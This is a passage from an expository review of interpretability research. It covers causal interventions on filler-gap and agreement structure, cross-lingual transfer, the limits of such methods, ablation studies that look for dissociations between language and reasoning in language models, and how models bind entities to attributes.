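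Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether language models use a shared mechanism to process seven such constructions. They built pairs of sentence openings, one with a filler and one without. The brackets below show a suitable next word or punctuation mark.

| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler |
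|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked [.] | I know that the man liked [him] |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked [.] | I wonder if the man liked [him] |
| Direct question | Who did the man like [?] | Did the man like [him] |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked [was] | The boy and the man liked [him] |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked [.] | It was clear that the man liked [the boy] |
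| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked [was] | That the man liked [it] |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked [.] | Actually, the man liked [the boy] |

Other versions used a filler that referred to a thing instead of a person ("I know what the man built") or put a second clause between the filler and the gap ("I know who the nurse said that the man liked").

The models were three members of the Pythia family, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. Researchers can inspect both the weights and the training text of these models. Boguraev and colleagues used a version of DAS that learns a single direction $a$, a vector of length 1, and changes the activations only along it:

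$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big( (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}) \cdot a \big)\, a$$

If the base is "I know that the man liked" and the source is "I know who the man liked", a successful intervention makes the model predict a full stop instead of "him". Boguraev and colleagues learned a separate direction for every layer and every position from the filler onwards. They trained these directions on 200 sentences and their partners, then measured on new sentences how far the swap shifted the odds towards the source's continuation.

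They then tested each direction on constructions they had not used to find it. If a model had an unrelated mechanism for each construction, a direction learned from the other constructions should have little effect on clefts. They used two controls to check for other explanations. One was subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words but involves no gap. The other used the same continuations without a filler. "Last night some man ran" can end there, but "Last night some man liked" needs an object. A direction that only made full stops more likely would also work on this control.

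Directions transferred to the held-out constructions much better than to either control. The difference was statistically significant at every position in the one-clause sentences and at nearly every position in the longer ones. Results were similar for all three model sizes. This is good evidence that the models represent something common to the seven constructions.

### What the gap experiments suggest to linguists

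Directions transferred less well between people and things, even within the same construction. Standard linguistic theory doesn't predict this, because it usually gives "who" and "what" the same structure here. Boguraev and colleagues compare the result to an effect in human speech, in which a recently heard structure influences a speaker more when the new sentence shares words with the old one.

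The frequency of a construction also seemed to affect how well directions transferred. In a collection of 16,622 English sentences from the web, the researchers counted 504 relative clauses and 308 embedded questions, but only 20 clefts, 6 pseudo-clefts and 6 topicalizations. Directions learned from other constructions tended to work better on rare constructions than on common ones. Directions learned from common constructions also had a weak tendency to work on other constructions. Boguraev and colleagues infer that common constructions appear often enough in training for a model to develop robust mechanisms for them, which it reuses for rarer ones.

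Two constructions did not fit the pattern. Topicalization is rare but benefited little from the others, and relative clauses are the most common but helped the others little. Boguraev and colleagues suggest this is because both are unlike the rest. Topicalization moves a full phrase such as "the boy", rather than a question word, to the front, and relative clauses attach to a noun. More generally, transfer was stronger between constructions with the same type of filler and similar surroundings, for example when both sat under the same kind of phrase. The researchers think frequency, type of filler and surrounding context could motivate changes to linguistic theory.

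The evidence for shared representations is stronger than the evidence about what shapes them, because there are only seven constructions and they differ in many ways at once. To test the role of frequency, researchers could train otherwise identical models on text altered to make clefts common and questions rare.

Transfer between one-clause and two-clause sentences was also incomplete. A direction learned from one-clause sentences worked at the start of two-clause sentences, lost its effect around the first verb, and recovered by the last verb, just before the gap. The initial success is unsurprising, since the model reads from left to right and nothing before a verb like "said" signals a second clause. The later loss is harder to reconcile with the idea that models use one mechanism regardless of the distance between filler and gap.

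Boguraev and colleagues don't claim to show how people process these sentences. Uneven transfer might mean that the models have imperfectly learned a clean human rule, or that the human categories are fuzzy. The test sentences also all came from templates, so they differ from ordinary writing.

### Transferring mechanisms between languages

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, August 2026) extended the method to 15 languages. It examined subject-verb agreement, the choice between "he" and "she" after a name, and filler-gap questions. The four models used were mGPT, Tiny Aya and two small versions of Meta's Llama 3.2. Some languages were unsuitable for some tests (Chinese, for example, lacks grammatical number), but seven European languages appeared in all three tests.

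A direction learned from "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are" might also switch an Italian sentence from "è" to "sono". This transfer between languages occurred for all three constructions in all four models. The directions had significantly less effect on controls that paired the same sentences with unrelated words or used a different construction.

Such a direction might only link words with their translations, such as "men" with "uomini", and have nothing to do with grammar. The researchers therefore tested number agreement and filler-gap questions with continuations that had not appeared in training, and the directions still transferred. They could not run this check on pronouns because they found no alternative words that worked in all the languages.

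Transfer was stronger between languages with more similar syntax, while belonging to the same family, such as Romance or Slavic, predicted transfer less consistently. But languages with similar syntax also tend to share related words and word-pieces, and the study had too few languages to separate these influences. Shared word-pieces cannot be the whole explanation, since directions also transferred between languages with different scripts.

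The researchers had expected languages with more training text to supply mechanisms to the others. They could examine this only in mGPT, the one model with open training data. In mGPT, languages that supplied transferable directions usually benefited from other languages' directions too, and these "hub" languages tended to be syntactically similar to many others. The researchers conclude that similarity matters more than the amount of text. For agreement and filler-gap questions, a language's role as a hub correlated only weakly with its amount of text (0.23 and 0.20, where 1 is a perfect relationship), which fits this conclusion. For pronouns, however, the correlation with text was 0.72, not far below the 0.85 for similarity. The conclusion is tentative, as the researchers acknowledge, because each calculation included only 7 to 13 languages.

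One proposed test uses bilingual speakers, who are more likely to use a grammatical structure in one language after hearing it in the other. If models and people organise grammar alike, this effect should be stronger for pairs of languages that show more transfer in models. The prediction is useful because it could easily turn out to be wrong.

Even a successful direction would not be a complete mechanism. Besides singular and plural, Arabic has a dual form for exactly two things. An English number direction might work poorly in Arabic for that reason, but researchers could not discover the dual, or how the model handles it, from that failure.

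### Several explanations that pass the same test

In all these experiments, researchers began with a hypothesis and searched for a place in the network that fitted it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which asks whether mechanistic explanations are unique, calls this strategy "what-then-where". A perfect score means that the hypothesis correctly predicts the effect of every intervention tested, but another hypothesis may do so too.

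This can easily happen with the adding network when the researcher is free to choose a direction. Suppose a layer holds $a$, $b$ and $c$ separately and the network adds them only at the end, so that it never stores $a+b$ or $b+c$. DAS could still find a direction along which $a$ and $b$ rise together. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 9), swapping the activations along this direction changes the layer to (4, 5, 3), and the output is 12. Swapping along the direction on which $b$ and $c$ rise together changes the layer to (1, 6.5, 7.5), and the output is 15. The hypothesis that the network stores $a+b$ and the hypothesis that it stores $b+c$ therefore both pass, although the same source distinguished them when the researcher swapped a fixed location.

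Geiger and colleagues met a similar problem in a real language model. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". Their causal model had one variable for whether the word in the first sentence implies the word in the second ("taxi" implies "car") and another for whether the sentences contain "not", which reverses the answer. This model reached 100% accuracy, but one in which the same layer only stores the word from the first sentence reached 96%. They could also split the supposed implication variable into two parts that held the identities of the two words, with up to 98% accuracy. BERT had apparently stored both words but not yet computed whether one implies the other.

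This result also suggests a remedy. Researchers can test rival hypotheses and check whether a variable has simpler parts. In the task with pairs of objects, Geiger and colleagues could not extract the identity of the first object from the variable for its pair, so that network does seem to have computed whether the objects matched. Two successful explanations may also be compatible. A location that holds two words will behave as if it held their relation whenever a researcher swaps both words together. That coarser description is enough for some purposes, but it would mislead a psychologist who wanted to know when the network computes the relation.

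A rotation at least limits what the alignment can do. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a limit, and under assumptions the researchers consider reasonable, any network can be aligned with any algorithm. A sufficiently flexible map from activations to variables can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, much as a large probe can memorise labels. Sutter and colleagues argue that causal abstraction therefore needs an additional assumption about how networks encode information, for example that features lie along directions. Without one, they see no principled way to balance a map's simplicity against its accuracy.

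Even with rotations, DAS can score above chance on a network that has learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues applied it to networks with random weights. DAS did no better than chance in small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. They see the results as reassurance that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure. The results are also a reason to run the same control on large models, which offer more directions to search. The filler-gap studies reduce the risk of a spurious result by allowing only one direction and testing it on constructions or languages not used to find it.

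### Interventions that take an unused route

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described a further problem, which they called an interpretability illusion. Changing a model's internal state along a direction can produce the predicted output through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

Suppose two of a network's activations are $u$ and $v$. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second affects the verb, since the network adds $v$ to its score for the plural form, but $v$ is 0 for all ordinary sentences. The network really learns the subject's number from somewhere else. A singular base therefore has the activations (−1, 0) and a plural source has (1, 0). DAS might select the diagonal direction $a = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The swap then gives

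$$(-1, 0) + \big( (2, 0)\cdot a \big)\, a = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

Now $v$ is 1, and if that changes the score enough, the network chooses the plural verb. The researcher would conclude that the network uses this direction to represent number, even though $u$ has no effect and $v$ normally carries no information.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that DAS assumes the activations contain one part for each variable and a further part for activity that does not affect behaviour. The number $u$ should go in that further part, but the search gives a good score to any direction that produces the right output.

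In 2024, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and other developers of DAS replied that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that seem intuitively correct. They also argued that the illusions reported in practice resulted from how the critics trained and evaluated their interventions. The reply weakens the claim that such illusions are common, but the arithmetic above shows that they are possible.

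Researchers can check for the problem by copying all the activations at the location. In the example, this changes the activations to (1, 0), leaves $v$ at 0 and has no effect on the verb. If a swap along one direction works much better than a swap of everything, there is reason to doubt the direction. Successful transfer between constructions does not rule out an illusion, since $u$ might track the same property in all of them. The English and multilingual results are therefore stronger evidence that models represent different constructions in similar ways than that models rely on these directions when making ordinary predictions.

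### When to expect the same mechanism in another model

A mechanism that passes all these tests in one model may still be specific to that model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compares this problem to psychology, where researchers study a sample of people to learn about people in general. Nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be, and the available models reflect the interests of the companies and laboratories that built them.

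It is also unclear what would make two mechanisms in different models the same. Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so having the same number is not evidence that two heads correspond. Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence. Two mechanisms might do the same job, sit at a similar depth, emerge at the same point in training, connect to similar components, or occupy similar regions in the space of weights or activations. He considers the first the minimum and says the others add confidence and make the comparison more informative.

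Trott examined when and at what depth models form heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, which supply information to induction heads. He used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights, each size trained from nine random starting points, and measured the heads' attention on English stories at 16 stages of training. Strong attention to the previous token appeared in all the models after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve accounted for 95% of the variation in its strength across models and stages. In larger models, it appeared slightly earlier, grew faster and became stronger. The layer where these heads formed was less consistent. In the smallest model, for instance, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the random starting point.

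This was an easy case, as Trott acknowledges, because the heads are simple and the models are nearly identical in design and trained on the same text. He also measured where the heads attend, not what they do to the output, so showing that they have the same function would require interventions.

Trott argues that researchers would still need to generalise across models even if automated tools could soon map every new one from scratch, because making sense of all those maps would require a theory of what makes models similar or different.

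The shared filler-gap representation appeared in three sizes of Pythia and, across languages, in four other models. This is modest evidence that it is general, but all of these models are transformers. Boguraev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Howitt and others in which recurrent networks trained on particular filler-gap constructions generalised little to others. That study measured behaviour and used a different training method, so it doesn't show that the transformer design is responsible, but it is a reason not to expect the mechanism in every network that learns English. Layer numbers have no obvious counterpart in people, but the timing of learning might. If learners build rare constructions out of common ones, children should generally master questions before clefts, and practice with questions should help them with clefts more than practice with relative clauses does.

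## Disabling parts of a model to find separate abilities

The studies of agreement and filler-gap sentences looked for mechanisms within language. A broader question is whether a model uses one set of components for language and others for arithmetic or working out what someone believes. Neuropsychologists have long asked the same question about people by studying which abilities patients lose and which they keep after brain damage.

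### Single and double dissociations

Suppose a stroke patient can no longer produce grammatical sentences but still does arithmetic well. Losing one ability while keeping another is called a single dissociation. It suggests that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain, but both might depend on the same part, with grammar needing more of it. Partial damage to that part could then impair grammar and leave arithmetic intact.

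A double dissociation adds a patient with the opposite pattern. In these invented scores, healthy people would get about 95% on both tests.

| | Grammar test | Arithmetic test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patient A | 35% | 90% |
| Patient B | 92% | 40% |

If grammar and arithmetic relied on the same resource and grammar only needed more of it, patient B should do even worse at grammar than at arithmetic. Patient B does better at grammar, which rules out that explanation. The two abilities may still have something in common, just as a car's horn and headlights can fail separately although both need the battery. Researchers who examine enough patients may also find two opposite cases by chance, so the evidence is better when they can choose in advance what to damage.

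*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) summarises the evidence that language has its own network in the human brain. Neuroscientists find this network with a localizer, which compares brain activity during sentences with activity during lists of non-words. The regions that respond more to sentences lie mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere, and they respond little to arithmetic or music. People with damage confined to these regions have serious trouble with language but largely keep their arithmetic, general reasoning and theory of mind (the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others). Demanding problems engage a different system, the multiple demand network, and thinking about other minds engages a third, centred on the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes.

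Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues built on this work in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). They distinguished formal linguistic competence, such as knowledge of grammar and word forms, from functional competence, which includes the reasoning and world knowledge people need to use language. The neuroscience behind the distinction is not settled. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle mention critics who think the distinction relies too heavily on brain imaging, and others who reject separating formal from functional language use.

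### Running a localizer on a language model

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the sentence localizer to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded every unit, meaning every number in the output of every layer. A Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 units. For each unit they calculated how reliably its activation differed between the two conditions:

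$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_{S} - \bar{a}_{N}}{\sqrt{s_S^2/240 + s_N^2/240}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_S$ and $\bar{a}_N$ are the unit's average activations for sentences and non-words, and $s_S^2$ and $s_N^2$ are the variances. The units with the highest values of $t$ made up the model's "language network". The researchers then ablated these units by setting them to zero, and compared the damage with the damage from zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units.

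Across ten models, ablating 0.125% of the units substantially reduced scores on three sets of language tests. The effect was 0.8 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.1 for random units. When the researchers ablated 1%, a Mistral model continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool". After a random ablation of the same size, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

The random control shows that the selected units matter more than most, but not that they matter only for language. A patient with aphasia can show that she can still do arithmetic, but a model that can only repeat "fool" would fail any test that requires a written answer, even if its other abilities were intact. The researchers also tried localizers for reasoning and theory of mind, but found specialised units for reasoning in only three of the ten models and for theory of mind in only four.

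### Objections to zeroing units

Hanna and colleagues offered a different explanation for the damage. Some neurons in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than those of other neurons in the same layer, and rounding their values can ruin a model's performance. A search for differences in activation might pick out these outliers. Setting them to zero would give later layers input unlike anything they received in training, and the model would break down even if the neurons had nothing to do with language.

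The objection to zeroing is sound, but the argument about selection is weaker. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves its $t$ value unchanged, so large activations alone do not put a unit at the top of the ranking. Outliers could still rank highly if they reliably distinguish sentences from non-words. A suitable control would ablate units with equally large activations but no preference for sentences, and a random sample rarely provides such units.

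Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, used a stricter comparison. They tested 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion weights. For theory of mind, they contrasted ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph. Both kinds of story require the reader to track something that no longer matches reality, but only the false-belief stories involve a mind. For mathematics, they contrasted hard sums with easy ones. They zeroed the most active 1% of units and, as controls, the least active 1% and 15 random selections.

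Ablating the most active units did not reduce scores significantly more than the controls did. On one mathematics test, ablating the *least* active units lowered scores the most. Ablating the units from the mathematics localizer also lowered scores on all three theory-of-mind tests more than ablating the units from the theory-of-mind localizer did. In a patient study, these results would not show even a single dissociation.

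The localizers may be part of the problem. Ten stories per condition is a small sample, and a contrast between hard and easy sums cancels out whatever both kinds need, so it may miss the units that do the adding. But a brain localizer has the same limitation, so its success in people doesn't guarantee that it will find the right units in a model.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) addressed the shortage of material by having GPT-5 write new items modelled on earlier brain-imaging experiments, for a total of 1,400. In one false-belief item, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the model must say where Tom will look. The matching control asks what an outdated bus timetable lists. Other items used the same story for both conditions and changed only the question.

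The researchers hypothesised that models use shared mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which is interpreting what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Irony, for example, is hard to recognise without knowing something about what the speaker believes. Across 48 models, scores on the two kinds of test were correlated (0.68), but a generally better model would do better on both even without shared mechanisms. The researchers therefore disabled the units that their localizers found in 20 models and compared the effect with that of disabling the same number of units that showed the least contrast between conditions.

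Ablating the theory-of-mind units reduced performance on both theory of mind and pragmatics, but only by slightly more than the control ablation did. On the scale of the statistical model, theory of mind dropped by 0.25, an estimated 0.06 more than with the control, and pragmatics dropped by 0.30, an estimated 0.07 more. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from zeroing that many units, regardless of which ones they are.

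The ablation had no clear effect on general language tests, but this does not establish a dissociation between social reasoning and language. An effect may be detectable on only one of two tests even if it is the same size on both, and the data did not clearly support the researchers' prediction that the ablation would harm pragmatics more than general language. Ablating the units that two of the localizers found also impaired the models' ability to track which object is in which box about as much as it impaired social reasoning. The shared mechanism may therefore keep track of people and things in a story rather than represent minds.

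### Overlap of components and transfer of function

Ablation shows which units a model needs for a task, but those units may not be enough to perform it. A circuit should be sufficient as well. Hanna and colleagues therefore compared circuits, which they described as sets of connections between attention heads and perceptrons. To test a circuit for agreement, they ran a model on "The keys on the cabinet" but replaced everything that passed through connections outside the circuit with values from "The key on the cabinet". If the circuit is sufficient, the model should still prefer "are". This method avoids zeros, because every replacement value comes from a real sentence. The score, called faithfulness, is

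$$F = \frac{m_C - m_{\varnothing}}{m - m_{\varnothing}}$$

where $m$ measures the intact model's preference for the right answer, $m_{\varnothing}$ is the same measure on the altered sentence, and $m_C$ is the measure with only the circuit intact. For example, if the intact model prefers "are" by 0.9, the altered sentence gives −0.9 and the circuit alone gives 0.6, then $F$ is 1.5/1.8, or 0.83.

The researchers found circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 for five formal and five functional tasks, in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. The formal tasks included agreement and plurals of invented words. The functional tasks included naming capitals and completing "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year. They then compared the circuits in two ways. The first was overlap, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number in either.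 If the circuits have $n_1$ and $n_2$ connections and share $s$ of them, the overlap is

$$\frac{s}{n_1 + n_2 - s}$$

The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one, so by this measure formal tasks do not have a network of their own. The researchers also measured transfer, which is how faithful one task's circuit is when the model performs another task. Median transfer was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but 0.01 to 0.05 between the two groups. All these scores are low, but when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks ended up together. The grouping was even clearer for circuits made of individual neurons.

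Overlap and transfer can give different results because overlap counts every connection equally. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. If those 20 account for most of the performance on both tasks, each circuit may perform the other's task fairly well. A difference in size also limits overlap. The agreement circuit contained 0.71% of a model's connections on average, and the circuit for remembering the colours of objects contained 3%. Even if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger, their overlap could be only about 0.24.

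Hanna and colleagues consider transfer an important measure because it reflects how much each connection matters. This makes it a better guide than overlap to whether two tasks share a mechanism, although overlap is closer to what brain imaging measures. But a circuit may also score well on transfer just because it includes so much of the model, or because it leaves out connections that normally make the right answer less likely.

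### Sums and sentences

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used the same two measures to compare language with arithmetic. Varley and colleagues had already compared the two in people in 2005, and found that patients with severely impaired grammar could still solve sums with nested parts. The new study used ten tasks and five models. One control presented the same sums in digits and in words, and another asked the model to spell out a sum without solving it.

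The scores below are for Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba. Each row shows how well the circuit for one task performs the tasks in the columns. In the last task, the model must say, for example, that roses are flowers.

| Circuit found for | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Agreement | Naming a category |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
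| Agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Naming a category | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language use largely separate circuits. The circuits for solving sums written in digits and in words were nearly interchangeable, so they do not depend on how the numbers are written. The circuits for spelling out a sum differed from those for solving it, although the input was the same.

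The separation is less even than that conclusion suggests. Arithmetic circuits in this model are useless for agreement, but the agreement circuit scores 0.24 on sums, 40% of the arithmetic circuit's score. The circuit for naming categories does better on sums than on agreement, which is hard to reconcile with a single language network. The pattern also varies between models. In Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from Google, the agreement circuit scores only 0.02 on sums. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few important connections may serve several tasks, in which case low overlap would not mean that the mechanisms are independent.

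Researchers also tested whether models use the same circuit to process structure in arithmetic and language. In "6 + 2 * 5" the multiplication comes first, and in "many students study" the first two words form a phrase. Some experiments on people suggest that processing structure in one domain influences processing in the other. In the models, the circuit for finding the first operation performed poorly at finding the phrase, and the reverse was also true. This may be because models do arithmetic by combining heuristics instead of working through the expression in order.

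### A double dissociation in larger models

The closest thing to a double dissociation so far comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks, which they divided into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning to match four networks in the brain. Each task consisted of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron $i$ in the perceptrons they calculated

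$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right) \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation and $L$ measures the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the two problems and the answer is sensitive to that response. A localizer checks only for a difference in activity.

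The 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores overlapped by 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% between tasks in different domains. The researchers then replaced the activations of one task's neurons during another task with values from the alternative problem, and measured how many percentage points of accuracy were lost.

| Neurons ablated | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
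|---|---:|---:|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Ablating language neurons mostly spares reasoning, and ablating reasoning neurons mostly spares language. Differences in difficulty alone could not produce both results. In their writing, models without the language neurons made grammatical errors but largely kept their ability to reason, while models without the physical reasoning neurons reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

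These results seem to contradict those of Jamaa and colleagues, whose localizers failed. The most likely explanation is that the studies chose neurons differently, because a neuron can be active during a task without influencing the answer. The tests also differ, since a short problem that depends on one changed detail is easier to disrupt selectively than a long story with several characters. Model size cannot be the main reason, because several models appear in both studies. Zeroing doesn't fully explain the difference either, since Han and colleagues got similar results when they used zeros.

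The disagreement with Hanna and colleagues about a shared language network is harder to resolve, because the two studies differ in model size, in which parts they compared and in how many parts they counted. A narrower study, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), supports the idea that grammatical abilities share units, but agreement is only one part of formal competence.

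Tasks in the same domain may also share neurons that are not involved in reasoning. For example, many of the formal problems have numerical answers, so neurons that help the model produce numbers could account for some of the overlap. The transfer between sums written in digits and sums written in words makes this less likely, though a neuron could promote numbers in both forms. Han and colleagues checked that similarity in meaning between the prompts did not explain the overlap. When they repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which cannot do the reasoning tasks, they found a division between language and the other tasks but none among the kinds of reasoning.

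### What separate neurons in a model say about the brain

Neuroscientists have proposed that the brain divides its work to save energy. Active neurons use a lot of energy, and using a small, dedicated group for each task keeps most of them inactive. Han and colleagues point out that language models developed specialised groups even though their training includes no penalty for active neurons. If their result holds up, specialisation can arise without pressure to save energy, though such pressure may still have shaped the human brain.

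Their explanation is that using separate neurons reduces interference between computations. A detective story, for example, may call for grammar, logic and guesses about motives at the same time. Separation also means that learning about one subject disrupts less of what the system has learned about another. This is plausible, but the ablations do not test it. Researchers could do so by training otherwise identical networks on the same tasks, either mixed together or in isolation, and checking whether specialisation appears mainly where the tasks compete.

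Han and colleagues also compare brains and models to bats and birds, which evolved wings independently. The comparison is imperfect because language models learn from text written by people. If human brains handle social and mathematical problems separately, the text may already reflect that division, and people tend to write about the two subjects in different places anyway. Abilities are also separated differently in a model, where the specialised neurons sit side by side in the same middle and late layers, in an arbitrary order. A brain network consists of regions, and a stroke can destroy some regions while sparing others.

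The four domains came from neuroscience, and for many of the 46 tasks, nobody has used a brain scanner to check which network people use. Han and colleagues suggest using models to predict this for new tasks. If a model handled spoken directions through a city with the same neurons as physical reasoning, a scan could show whether people following such directions use the brain's physical reasoning network. Several correct predictions of this kind would be better evidence that models and brains share an organisation than a match with divisions neuroscientists already knew about.

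## Testing whether networks use variables and relations

Knowing which neurons a model uses to reason does not explain how it reasons. The longest-running dispute about how reasoning works is over Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that thought needs symbols built from reusable parts. Researchers can now check whether large networks have anything like such symbols.

### What the classical argument predicts

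Someone who understands "Laura is a physicist. Greg is a nurse" can also understand "Greg is a physicist. Laura is a nurse". The two texts contain the same words, so a reader must keep a record of who has which job. Programmers do this with variables. A variable such as "Greg's job" can hold "nurse", "physicist" or any other value, and cognitive scientists call the link between a variable and its value binding. If a network binds values to variables, its record of who has which job should be separate from its representations of the people and the jobs. Changing only that record should then change the network's answer to a question such as "What is Greg's job?"

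The argument also requires rules that apply to any value. Given "lamp fox lamp" and "cup rain cup", most people would complete "tree shoe" with "tree". The words are arbitrary, so the only guide is the pattern ABA, in which A and B stand for any two words. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues used patterns like this with seven-month-old infants to argue that people process symbols.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a mind must have symbols, whether innate or learned. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) attribute a stronger claim to Marcus and others, that human-like abstraction depends on innate machinery for processing symbols. A network that learned to use symbols would be evidence against this stronger claim but not against Fodor and Pylyshyn's.

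### How a model records who has which job

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model marks the members of a pair with a shared abstract label, which they call a binding ID. In the example, Laura and "physicist" get the first label, and Greg and "nurse" get the second. The model adds each label to the activations as a vector:

$$z_{\text{Laura}} = f_E(\text{Laura}) + b_E(0), \qquad z_{\text{physicist}} = f_A(\text{physicist}) + b_A(0)$$

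$$z_{\text{Greg}} = f_E(\text{Greg}) + b_E(1), \qquad z_{\text{nurse}} = f_A(\text{nurse}) + b_A(1)$$

The $f$ vectors represent the person or job, and the $b$ vectors are the labels. Each label has two versions, $b_E$ for people and $b_A$ for jobs. When someone asks about Greg's job, the model looks for the job whose label matches Greg's.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two labels because they could not observe either label by itself. In the example, a researcher averages the activations for the second job across many texts with different people and jobs, then subtracts the average for the first job. The particular jobs cancel out, which leaves $\Delta = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$. Adding $\Delta$ to the activations for "physicist" and subtracting it from those for "nurse" swaps the labels without changing the jobs.

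| Change | Laura | Greg | physicist | nurse | Predicted answer for Greg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1st | 2nd | 1st | 2nd | nurse |
| Swap the jobs' labels | 1st | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | physicist |
| Swap the people's labels | 2nd | 1st | 1st | 2nd | physicist |
| Swap both | 2nd | 1st | 2nd | 1st | nurse |

The experiment tested LLaMA-30B on texts that paired people with countries, as in "Alice lives in the capital city of France". With the labels unchanged, the model named the right city at least 99% of the time. It gave that original answer at most 3% of the time when either set of labels was swapped, but at least 97% of the time when both were swapped. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

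The labels follow the order in which the pairs appear, so the model might simply be using each word's place in the text. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's information about word positions so that the two people swapped places, but the answers hardly changed. The labels are also fairly independent of the subject matter. In texts with three pairs, the researchers replaced the labels with ones from a task about coloured shapes. Accuracy was 71%, compared with 88% for labels from the original task and 33% for guessing. With labels from a task that had longer, more varied descriptions, accuracy was 47%.

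At the symposium that Leshinskaya and Webb organised, Feng also reported a way to decode the labels into statements such as "WorksAs(Laura, physicist)". He developed the decoder on simple templates, but it worked on short stories and Spanish translations too.

These experiments meet the first requirement well, since the record of who has which job can change while everything else stays the same. But Feng and Steinhardt found that the labels can be more or less alike, unlike a programmer's variables, which are either the same or different. The model confuses two pairs if their labels are too similar. They also found a question-answering task that the model solves without these labels, using a more direct form of binding.

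### Finding one item among twenty

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, examined how models find the right item in longer lists. They used interchange interventions on pairs of texts like these:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

Researchers copied the activations at the last token of the second text into the first text, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. The model's new answer depends on what those activations contain.

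| Mechanism | What the activations contain | New answer to the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "the pair with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |

All nine models in the study, with 2 to 72 billion weights, used a mixture of the three mechanisms. A transformer needs something like the reflexive mechanism, even though it seems roundabout, because tokens cannot attend to later tokens. The model processes "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so it cannot store "tea" at "Tim" for use in answering "Who loves tea?".

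With 20 groups of items, position determined the answer almost alone at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues captured this with a formula that gives each group $i$ a score:

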